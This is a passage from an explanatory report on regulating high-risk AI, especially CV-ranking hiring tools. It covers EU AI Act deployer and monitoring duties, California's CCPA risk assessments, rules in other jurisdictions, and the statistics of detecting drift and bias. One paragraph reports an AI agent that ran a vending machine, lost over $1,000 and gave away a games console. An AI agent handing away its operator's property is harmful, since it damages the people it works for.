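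Complaints deserve particular attention in the contract because few other signals come from the people a bad ranking hurts. Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the system's output can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

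The employer may need the software firm's help to give a meaningful explanation, because its recruiters cannot see why the tool ranked a CV fortieth. The firm also needs to know about the complaints that employers receive. If thirty employers each receive one complaint from an applicant returning from parental leave, none of them sees a pattern unless somebody collects all thirty.

The firm cannot simply show the supermarket chain how the tool performs at a rival chain, because its customers will regard their hiring figures as business secrets. An average across many employers causes fewer problems and is usually enough for an employer to see whether its own figures are unusual.

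Data protection law limits what the employer can share with the software firm. Records of who applied and who got the job are personal data, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. If the software firm handles applications only on the employer's instructions, it needs a separate legal basis to use them for its own purposes. Sharing only totals, which Article 4a already makes necessary for ethnic origin, avoids most of these problems, though a total can still identify someone if a shop had only one applicant from a particular group.

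A workable contract would require each employer to send the software firm quarterly totals of applicants and shortlisted candidates by sex and occupation, and to forward complaints about the tool with names removed. The firm would promise notice before each update, an anonymous average for comparison, and a copy of the logs if there is a dispute. A large supermarket chain can negotiate such terms, but a small employer will probably have to accept whatever the firm offers. The firm's standard contract will therefore largely determine what anyone can learn about the tool.

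Agents also involve the company behind the underlying model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing information gaps between this company, the provider of the system and the deployer. It also argues that duties that rely on providers disclosing information do not adequately deal with responsibility spread over so many organisations.

In one reported experiment, Anthropic, an AI company, let an agent run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, and two offices are a small sample. Still, Anthropic, as the provider, could not have learned from its own offices how the agent would behave at the newspaper's.

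### California's three-year review

Among rules for private employers outside the EU, California's come closest to a fixed timetable for reassessing risks, since Colorado's yearly assessments have been repealed and New York City's audit covers only bias. California's rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*.

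Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) lists six kinds of high-risk processing that require a risk assessment, both before a business starts the processing and while the processing continues. Gordon and Argento point out in *Time for HR Professionals and In-House Employment Counsel* that many uses of personnel data fall under the requirement.

A business must review each assessment at least every three years, and may use one assessment for a set of comparable activities, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes. After a material change, the business must update the assessment as soon as feasible, and within 45 calendar days at the latest. According to another law firm, Kegler Brown, a change is material if, for example, it creates new negative impacts.

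The 45 days run from the date of the change, so an employer that hears about an update late has already lost some of that time. Only a change that relates to the business's processing starts the deadline. If applicants begin writing their CVs with language models, the tool's results may shift even though the employer has changed nothing, and this probably would not start the 45 days. The three-year review should eventually catch such a shift if somebody measures it.

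The rules cover automated technology that makes a significant decision, such as whom to hire, without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency dropped that provision after public comments. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must now be able to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

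If a recruiter reads all forty applications, the ranking would fall outside this definition. If she opens only the top five, the tool has arguably rejected the other thirty-five by itself. An employer may therefore need to know how its recruiters use the ranking to tell whether it must do an assessment on this ground. The AI Act classifies CV-ranking tools as high-risk even when a human makes the final choice.

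California law is clearer than EU law about what the vendor must supply. A business that provides such technology to another business for significant decisions must share the facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. The agency narrowed this duty too, but an employer can still cite the rule when it asks the vendor for those facts.

The assessment's content is less demanding. It has to describe the purpose, the benefits, the negative impacts on privacy (including discrimination) and the safeguards. The draft would have required businesses to identify certain evaluations of their automated technology, but under the final rules they may consider policies, procedures and training to ensure that the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. As under Article 27, an employer can complete the document without measuring anything.

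Employers send the agency only a summary, which gives the number of assessments for each kind of processing and the categories of personal information involved. An executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the summary is true. It will not show what risks the employer found, because the agency dropped a plan to collect abridged assessments. FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) notes that the agency and the state's attorney general can demand the full report, which the employer must then deliver within 30 days.

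The first summaries, for 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028, and later ones are due every year. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026) adds that businesses must keep each assessment for as long as the processing continues or five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer. An investigator could therefore compare several versions of the same assessment.

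### Government agencies and South Korea

The US federal government has separate rules for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such high-impact AI before use, write an impact assessment and monitor the system for poor performance and adverse effects. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

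The assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, but the agency chooses the interval. The memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required a human review at least once a year. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver and reports it to OMB. Having to stop could be a more immediate threat than a fine, though the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system.

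Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put a system into operation. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Departments must publish the results, and they must review the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. Journalists and researchers can compare the published results with how the system works in practice. Neither Article 27 nor the Californian rules offer this basis for comparison.

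South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and counts hiring and loan screening among its high-impact uses. Companies that develop AI, or offer products and services based on it, must operate a risk management plan, protect users and provide human oversight. They need only try to assess the effect on fundamental rights in advance. An employer that only buys a hiring tool appears to be a user under the Act's definitions, in which case these duties apply to the vendor, not the employer.

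| Rules | Who assesses | When to repeat | Who receives the result | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26 (hiring tools: from December 2027) | Every deployer, by monitoring | Continuously, as the instructions require | Provider; authority if there is a risk or serious incident | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 27 (same date for Annex III systems) | Public bodies, providers of public services, users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance | When the deployer considers an element out of date | Market surveillance authority | Left to each member state |
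| California (since January 2026) | Businesses under the CCPA that carry out listed high-risk processing | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | Agency: yearly summary, full report on demand | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional |
| US federal agencies (practices due by April 2026) | The agency | On the agency's own schedule | The agency itself; OMB oversees compliance | Ending use of the system; no fine |
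| South Korea (since January 2026) | Developers and companies offering AI products or services | No fixed interval for the risk management plan | No routine filing of the impact assessment | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order; at least a year's grace period |
| Canadian federal departments (since 2019) | The department | On a schedule, and when functionality or scope changes | The public | Internal government measures; no fine |

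An organisation covered by several of these regimes does not have to write a new assessment from scratch for each one. The California Privacy Protection Agency lets a business use an assessment it prepared for another purpose, as long as it meets the Californian requirements or the business adds what is missing. A retailer with shops in California and the EU could therefore base its Californian assessment on the one it wrote under the GDPR. It could also review its European hiring tool when it does the three-year Californian review, although the AI Act sets no such deadline.

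## Which systems are covered, from when, and what happens when a system changes?

The EU duties described so far apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. The second is that it is a product regulated by EU safety law, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check before sale.

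Providers classify their own systems. A provider can conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the system. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception, so most tools that rank applicants do not qualify. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) explains that a provider that promotes its product for high-risk uses cannot escape the rules by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

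The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the second route. AI that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would normally exclude software that shortens the wait for a lift but cover software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. The European Parliament and Council also took machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation.

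### The new dates

The Omnibus delayed the start for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The table combines these dates with the other milestones in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the deadlines for older systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
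| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to designate authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | All rules without a date of their own, including most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
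| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's rules for older AI components of the large EU IT systems listed in Annex X |

The preamble to the Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, and that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

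The Commission originally wanted the rules to start only after it had decided that enough support was in place. A working paper from the Council of the EU describes the two final dates as safeguards in case the Commission had not decided by June 2027. The adopted law keeps these dates and no longer makes the start depend on a Commission decision. Providers therefore know when the rules start, but they may have to comply before the remaining standards exist.

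### Do monitoring and incident reporting already apply?

The amended Article 113, which sets these dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the classification in Article 6, risk management, quality management, corrective action and the deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27. Post-market monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73) are in Chapter IX. Article 113 gives that chapter no special date, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply.

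Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, follows this literal reading. It records that Articles 72 and 73 became applicable to providers of AI in regulated products on 2 August 2026, and describes this as bringing the duty forward. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*, the rule on such products "and the corresponding obligations" would originally have applied from August 2027. The Omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of three sections. If the literal reading is right, the Omnibus gave manufacturers a year less to prepare their monitoring, although it was intended to give them more time.

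Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law the other way. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting too. The argument for this view is that Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk only under Article 6, which does not apply yet. The Council of the EU working paper, written before the final text, accepts that no system counts as high-risk until then. It also notes that duties outside the three sections "may already apply", such as the right to an explanation in Article 86. The two points are compatible, because a duty can be in force before any system falls under it.

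The European Commission's statements favour the later dates but do not address the conflict directly. In September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced that incident reporting would apply from August 2026. The Commission's current timeline lists the rules that authorities enforce from that month. It includes those on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy, but not those on monitoring and incident reporting. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm the postponement of Article 6 itself.

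The better reading is that the monitoring rules start on the later dates. Under Article 72, providers monitor to evaluate compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which do not apply yet. The preamble to the Omnibus also calls for monitoring and incident rules for machinery by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the AI Act's own high-risk rules. Matching that date would make little sense if the AI Act's monitoring rules had started two years earlier.

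The exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2) is a further argument, and perhaps the strongest. It exempts high-risk systems marketed before the relevant Chapter III date from the whole Act, apart from the prohibitions, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. Every hiring tool now in use was marketed before that date. Even if Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, they therefore cover practically no systems before December 2027.

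### The exemption for existing systems

Most existing systems keep this exemption indefinitely. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that if a provider lawfully markets a single unit before the cutoff date, it may go on selling other units of the same type and model without new obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the cutoff date depends on the type of system, so AI in regulated products has until August 2028.

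The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that buys an exempt hiring tool in 2029 will have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it, keep its logs or assign trained people to oversee it. Data protection and equality law will still apply.

Suppose the software firm sells its first licence in November 2027.

| Date | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | The supermarket chain buys the first licence and starts using the tool | The tool is on the market before the date |
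| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start for hiring | Neither the firm nor the chain has high-risk duties for this tool |
| March 2028 | The firm sells the same version to 200 more employers | The exemption covers them too |
| June 2028 | The firm repairs a login fault and changes the colours on the screen | The exemption almost certainly continues |
| January 2029 | The firm replaces the language model that reads the CVs | This is probably a significant design change, so the firm needs a conformity assessment and a monitoring plan, and employers using the new version come under Article 26 |
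| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for public authorities arrives | If the firm intends the tool for public authorities, it must comply even without a design change |

A competitor that sells its first licence on 3 December 2027 has to comply from the start, even if its product works exactly the same way.

The software firm sells to supermarkets and banks, but also to a public hospital and perhaps a city council. If its documents describe the tool as suitable for public employers, the tool is probably "intended to be used by public authorities" and has to comply by August 2030. The firm is unlikely to maintain a separate, older version for private customers, so they might benefit as well. It could instead stop selling to public bodies.

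Critics objected to the exemption while the Omnibus was still being negotiated (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system, for example, could stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and said it encourages companies to market their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

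Most business software changes frequently, so many tools will lose the exemption in the normal course of development. But a provider can save money by leaving an old design alone, and a system that stays the same while jobs and applicants change is especially prone to drift. The exemption may also discourage repairs. If the software firm discovers in 2029 that its tool ranks women too low, and fixing the fault requires a redesign, the redesign will bring the tool under the Act. The firm can avoid this by leaving the fault in place, though doing so may break equality law.

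### What counts as a substantial modification?

Article 111(2) exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly, but the Act does not define a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, simplifies this by saying that the exemption lasts until someone "substantially" modifies the system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification differently, as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. An exempt tool never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare a new one with. The two tests can also give different answers, since a provider could change a tool's intended purpose without changing its design.

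A system already under the Act counts as new after a substantial modification and needs a new conformity assessment. The provider of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself, which requires testing and documentation but not waiting for an outside certifier.

The definition does not specify whether an improvement can "affect" compliance. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, compares the definition with the Machinery Regulation, under which a substantial modification must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The AI Act has no such condition. Its preamble is broader than the definition and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

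Four changes to the hiring tool show how the definition works.

The firm might retrain the ranking model on last year's applications. If it described this retraining in the initial assessment, including the data and the expected performance, the new version is normally the same system. Article 43 states this rule expressly for systems that continue to learn after release. Planned retraining is harder to classify when it has an unplanned result. For example, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates might fall from 0.93 to 0.80, which the firm did not foresee. Article 43 protects changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance, so this version should not qualify.

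Replacing the underlying language model is more likely to be a substantial modification. It resembles the change of software architecture mentioned in the preamble. Switching to another company's model could also change which applicants benefit, since Xu and colleagues found that most models favour CVs they wrote themselves. A provider could write in its first assessment that it will "upgrade to newer models", but it cannot describe the performance of a model that does not exist yet. It could describe the tests that any replacement must pass, but the Act does not settle whether that is enough. The model's supplier may also update it without telling the provider. Since the definition of substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change, the provider could end up with a new system without knowing it.

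A new prompt (the written instructions that the tool gives the language model) can change how candidates are ranked, even though the model and the code stay the same. If the firm adds the sentence "Prefer candidates with continuous employment," applicants returning from parental leave may drop down the list that same day. The definition of a substantial modification depends on a change's effect, not its size, so this one sentence could qualify while a complete redesign of the screen might not. Under the exemption for older systems, which depends on changes to design, the firm would have a better chance of arguing that the sentence changes nothing significant. The only reliable way to tell a harmless rewording from a harmful one is to run the same set of test CVs before and after.

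Finally, the supermarket chain might use the tool to decide which current staff to make redundant. This is a new purpose, but the chain has not altered the software, and the definition requires "a change to an AI system". On a strict reading, the chain has not made a substantial modification or become a provider. It has still broken Article 26 by disregarding the instructions for use. A market surveillance authority could argue that a new purpose is itself a change to the system, because the definition mentions purpose, but the wording makes this hard to argue.

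The result is different if the chain takes a general chatbot and has it rank applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help with documents and technical access unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If it has, the chain would have to produce the technical documentation for a chatbot it did not build, with no right to help from the company that did.

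### When is it still the same system?

Ferrario, a philosopher of technology, argues that these problems are fundamentally about identity. When a provider updates a system, somebody has to decide whether it is still the one that passed the assessment. In one of his examples, a program sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it each night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

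Ferrario proposes to identify an AI system by its technical function, the requirements it must meet to work properly, and how well it meets them. It remains the same system only if none of these change. Unless the provider had planned for the age-bias constraints and new explanations in advance, they probably made the emergency program a different system by this test, because they changed its requirements.

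Ferrario's test differs from the Act's in how it treats drift. If the hiring tool's performance falls because applicants have changed, his third condition fails and the tool is no longer the same system. Under the Act, no substantial modification has occurred, because nobody changed the tool. The provider may have to correct it under Article 20, but drift alone never requires a new conformity assessment. This seems defensible, since providers would have less reason to look for drops in performance if each one meant repeating the whole assessment. But a system can drift far from what its provider tested without anyone reopening the original assessment.

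Ferrario's other argument concerns two systems that exist at the same time. The Act has no test for when they count as the same, and for uses such as hiring, no product law supplies one. If an authority finds a fault in one hiring tool, it may not be able to tell whether the order to correct it also covers a version that another company sells under a different name. The Omnibus has made the lack of a test more important, because the exemption depends on whether a later unit is of "the same type and model". That phrase is easier to apply to lifts than to online software that the provider configures differently for each employer.

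To decide when a system has changed too much, Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one overall level. Crossing a set boundary would trigger a new assessment, while small fluctuations would not. But a strong result on one measure can hide a poor one on another. A hiring tool that becomes faster and more accurate but shortlists fewer women could keep the same overall level, and equality law does not let an employer offset discrimination with gains in speed or accuracy. Setting a separate threshold for each measure, as in the specimen monitoring plan for the hiring tool, avoids this problem. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not tested it on real systems.

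### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

US medical device law deals with planned changes more directly. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out the changes it intends to make. Under guidance that the FDA finalised for AI devices in December 2024, the plan describes the changes, sets a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the plan cannot give the device a new intended use.

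The AI Act's rule on changes determined in advance follows the same idea, and the provider must describe those changes in its technical documentation. The main difference is who approves them. An FDA reviewer can reject a plan to "improve the model as needed" before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own plan, and the first outsider to read it may be an inspector responding to a complaint. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible.

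Advance approval is also limited because, according to Ferrario, it is practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, especially for systems built on generative AI. A plan works best for repeated changes of a known kind, such as retraining on new data from the same sources, and worst for a switch to a language model that does not exist yet.

A useful plan for the hiring tool could be short. The firm would retrain the ranking every quarter on applications for the same occupations. It would release the new version only if that version met, on the test data, the specimen monitoring plan's thresholds for women's shortlisting rate and for suitable applicants in the bottom half. If the new version missed either threshold, the firm would keep using the old one while it looked for the cause. An inspector could then check each update against the same figures the firm uses to monitor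 the tool in operation.

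## Can anyone measure whether a system has become riskier in use?

A threshold helps only if somebody has enough data to tell a real change from chance. For common errors whose outcomes are known quickly, a provider that pools data from many customers can often do this within weeks, while a single hospital or employer may need more than a year. For some risks, neither can detect a change because nobody ever learns whether the system was right.

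Few monitoring methods have been evaluated in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live operation.

### What monitoring computes

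The most direct measure is the error rate, the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of cases with a known outcome, but somebody has to decide which errors to count. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app that is claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 had melanoma, an app that always answered "no" would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would miss every case.

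The AI Act leaves the choice of metrics to providers, who must justify it in the technical documentation and state the system's accuracy for relevant groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and let providers set acceptable error levels. Two firms selling similar hiring tools may therefore track different errors.

When outcomes are unknown, a provider can compare recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period. It might find that more applicants now have gaps in their employment, or that the tool gives fewer high scores than last year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that such comparisons may flag shifts that don't affect performance.

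Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. The supermarket chain starts to attract younger applicants.
- Label shift: the outcomes become more or less common, as flu does in winter.
- Concept drift: the inputs look the same but now mean something else. The chain automates its warehouse, and the experience that used to predict good work no longer does.

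Pure concept drift is the hardest kind of drift for a provider to detect without outcome data, because neither the applications nor the way the tool ranks them changes.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a shift and then for a fall in performance larger than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. Without the tolerance, a provider with millions of cases would flag tiny drops that are statistically significant but harmless. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues described baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice.

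Monitoring can also compare groups, for example the shares of women and men on the shortlist. This needs only the tool's outputs and each applicant's group, so an employer can do it long before it knows how anyone performs in the job.

### How long it takes to notice that errors have doubled

Suppose a hospital's system is wrong in 1% of cases, and the true rate rises to 2%. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains how to derive the number of cases from the normal distribution. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, the formula is:

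n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02:

n = [(1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 790

Among 790 cases the hospital would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. It would raise the alarm at 13. (Because errors come in whole numbers, the actual risk of a false alarm is nearer 6%.)

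A hospital that learns the outcome of 50 cases a month needs 16 months to collect 790. A provider that pools 40 such hospitals receives 2,000 outcomes a month and needs about 12 days. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| True rise in the error rate | Cases with known outcomes | One deployer with 50 a month | Provider pooling 40 such deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 3 months | 2 days |
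| 1% to 2% | 790 | 16 months | 12 days |
| 1% to 1.5% | 2,830 | Almost 5 years | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,030 | 13 years | 4 months |

The formula is an approximation, so NIST's rule of thumb is that the sample should be large enough to expect at least five errors, which means 500 cases at a 1% error rate. A hospital with 50 cases a month would have to wait ten months before it could use this test.

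Pooling works when the rise affects everyone, as a bad update would, but it can hide a local problem. If errors double at one of the 40 hospitals and stay the same at the other 39, the pooled rate rises from 1% to 1.025%. Detecting that would take nearly a million cases, or about 41 years. The provider therefore also has to examine each hospital separately, and detection again takes 16 months. Local checks matter because performance can vary widely within one hospital network, as it did with version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

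Hospitals may also be unable or unwilling to hand over their records. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. One solution is to analyse the data at each hospital and send only totals to the provider. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two trusts of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), using old chest X-rays to simulate monitoring two commercial AI tools. They judged it technically feasible, though several of them work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

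### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure for comparing groups in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 40% of majority applicants and 32% of minority applicants, the minority's impact ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80. New York City's published bias audits use the same ratio.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several US agencies adopted in 1978 and the US government is now abandoning. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Department of Justice concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines conflict with federal employment law, and the federal personnel office removed them from its rules from 31 July. The National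 Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, scheduled a final decision on rescinding parts of them for November 2026. Employers can still calculate the ratio, but they have less reason to use 0.80 as the limit.

The limit was always crude. If a tool shortlists 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.89 and the tool passes, although it rejects women twice as often as men. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants, so a low ratio at a small employer may be due to chance.

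To find out how many applicants a reliable comparison takes, suppose the minority makes up a tenth of all applicants and the true selection rates are 40% and 32%. A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, so 1.96 replaces 1.645. The total number of applicants is:

N = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ s₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ s₂] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The selection rates are p₁ and p₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the groups' shares of all applicants. This gives:

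N = 7.85 × [0.24 ÷ 0.9 + 0.2176 ÷ 0.1] ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 3,000

Only 300 of these 3,000 applicants belong to the minority, and they account for almost 90% of the uncertainty. If both groups were the same size, about 1,120 applicants would be enough. A large supermarket chain may have 3,000 applicants in a month, while a firm with 100 a year would need 30 years to reach that number.

Even a sample of 3,000 applicants shows only that the rates differ, not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, about half of all samples will give a lower figure, however large the samples are.

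Pooling results from many employers can also show a gap between groups even when each employer shortlists both at the same rate. Suppose one employer shortlists half of the applicants from each group, and another shortlists a tenth. The first has 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, and the second has 100 majority and 900 minority applicants. Together they shortlist 46% of majority applicants and 14% of minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.30. A provider should compare the groups within each employer and occupation before combining the results.

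People can improve a ratio without treating anyone better, for instance by shortlisting more women they don't intend to hire. Participants in the workshops Rao and colleagues describe raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. Comparing job offers as well as shortlists makes the trick harder.

### Harms that nobody has seen yet

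A clean record does not prove that a harm is impossible. If the harm occurs with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p. So after n cases without harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. For a 1% rate, the rule gives 300 cases, close to the exact number of 299 given by Process Excellence Network, a trade website.

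If a hospital uses a system on 50 cases a month and sees no serious harm in a year (600 cases), the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 cases without serious harm, which would take 50 years. A provider with data from 40 such hospitals would need 15 months.

These figures hold only if somebody would have noticed the harm and the system stays the same. A provider that releases a new version every quarter collects 6,000 cases per version, so it cannot use one version's record to rule out a rate below one in 2,000. It can count cases from earlier versions only if it can show that the update did not affect the risk in question.

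### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A bank may learn only after several years whether a borrower repays, and an employer needs months to judge a new employee. If outcomes take two years, the provider that needs 12 days' worth of cases will detect a fault two years and 12 days after it began, and having more customers will shorten only the 12 days.

Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate performance without outcomes. One approach uses the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents such a tool, MOVAL, which reduced the error in estimates of classification accuracy by 36.4% compared with existing methods. Its developers say it can inform safe use but not guarantee it. This kind of estimate would be misleading if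 a model became less accurate without becoming less confident.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that uses disagreement between plausible versions of a model as a warning sign. It is designed to flag data shifts that damage the model's performance and ignore harmless ones. Its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift that a provider cannot fully check without outcome data.

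*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test on hospital data. The researchers built a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks and simulated its deployment with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They looked for shifts in the patient data without using the outcomes, then used the outcomes to check whether the shifts had worsened the model's predictions. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests produced detectable shifts, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade of another blood test at two hospitals produced no detectable shift.

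The effect of COVID-19 was harder to detect. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a rolling 14-day window. A quarterly average in a monitoring plan could miss a short disruption in the same way. However, a shorter window contains fewer cases, so it has less power to detect small changes.

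Changes in how people use a system can also be measured without data on outcomes, but they are hard to interpret. In the NHS simulation, Luis and colleagues had four readers at each site accept or reject the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one site and rose at the other. The tools had not changed, so the researchers suspected growing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The readers may instead have learned when the tool was reliable, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that period, so their results on inputs and AI outputs come from one site only.

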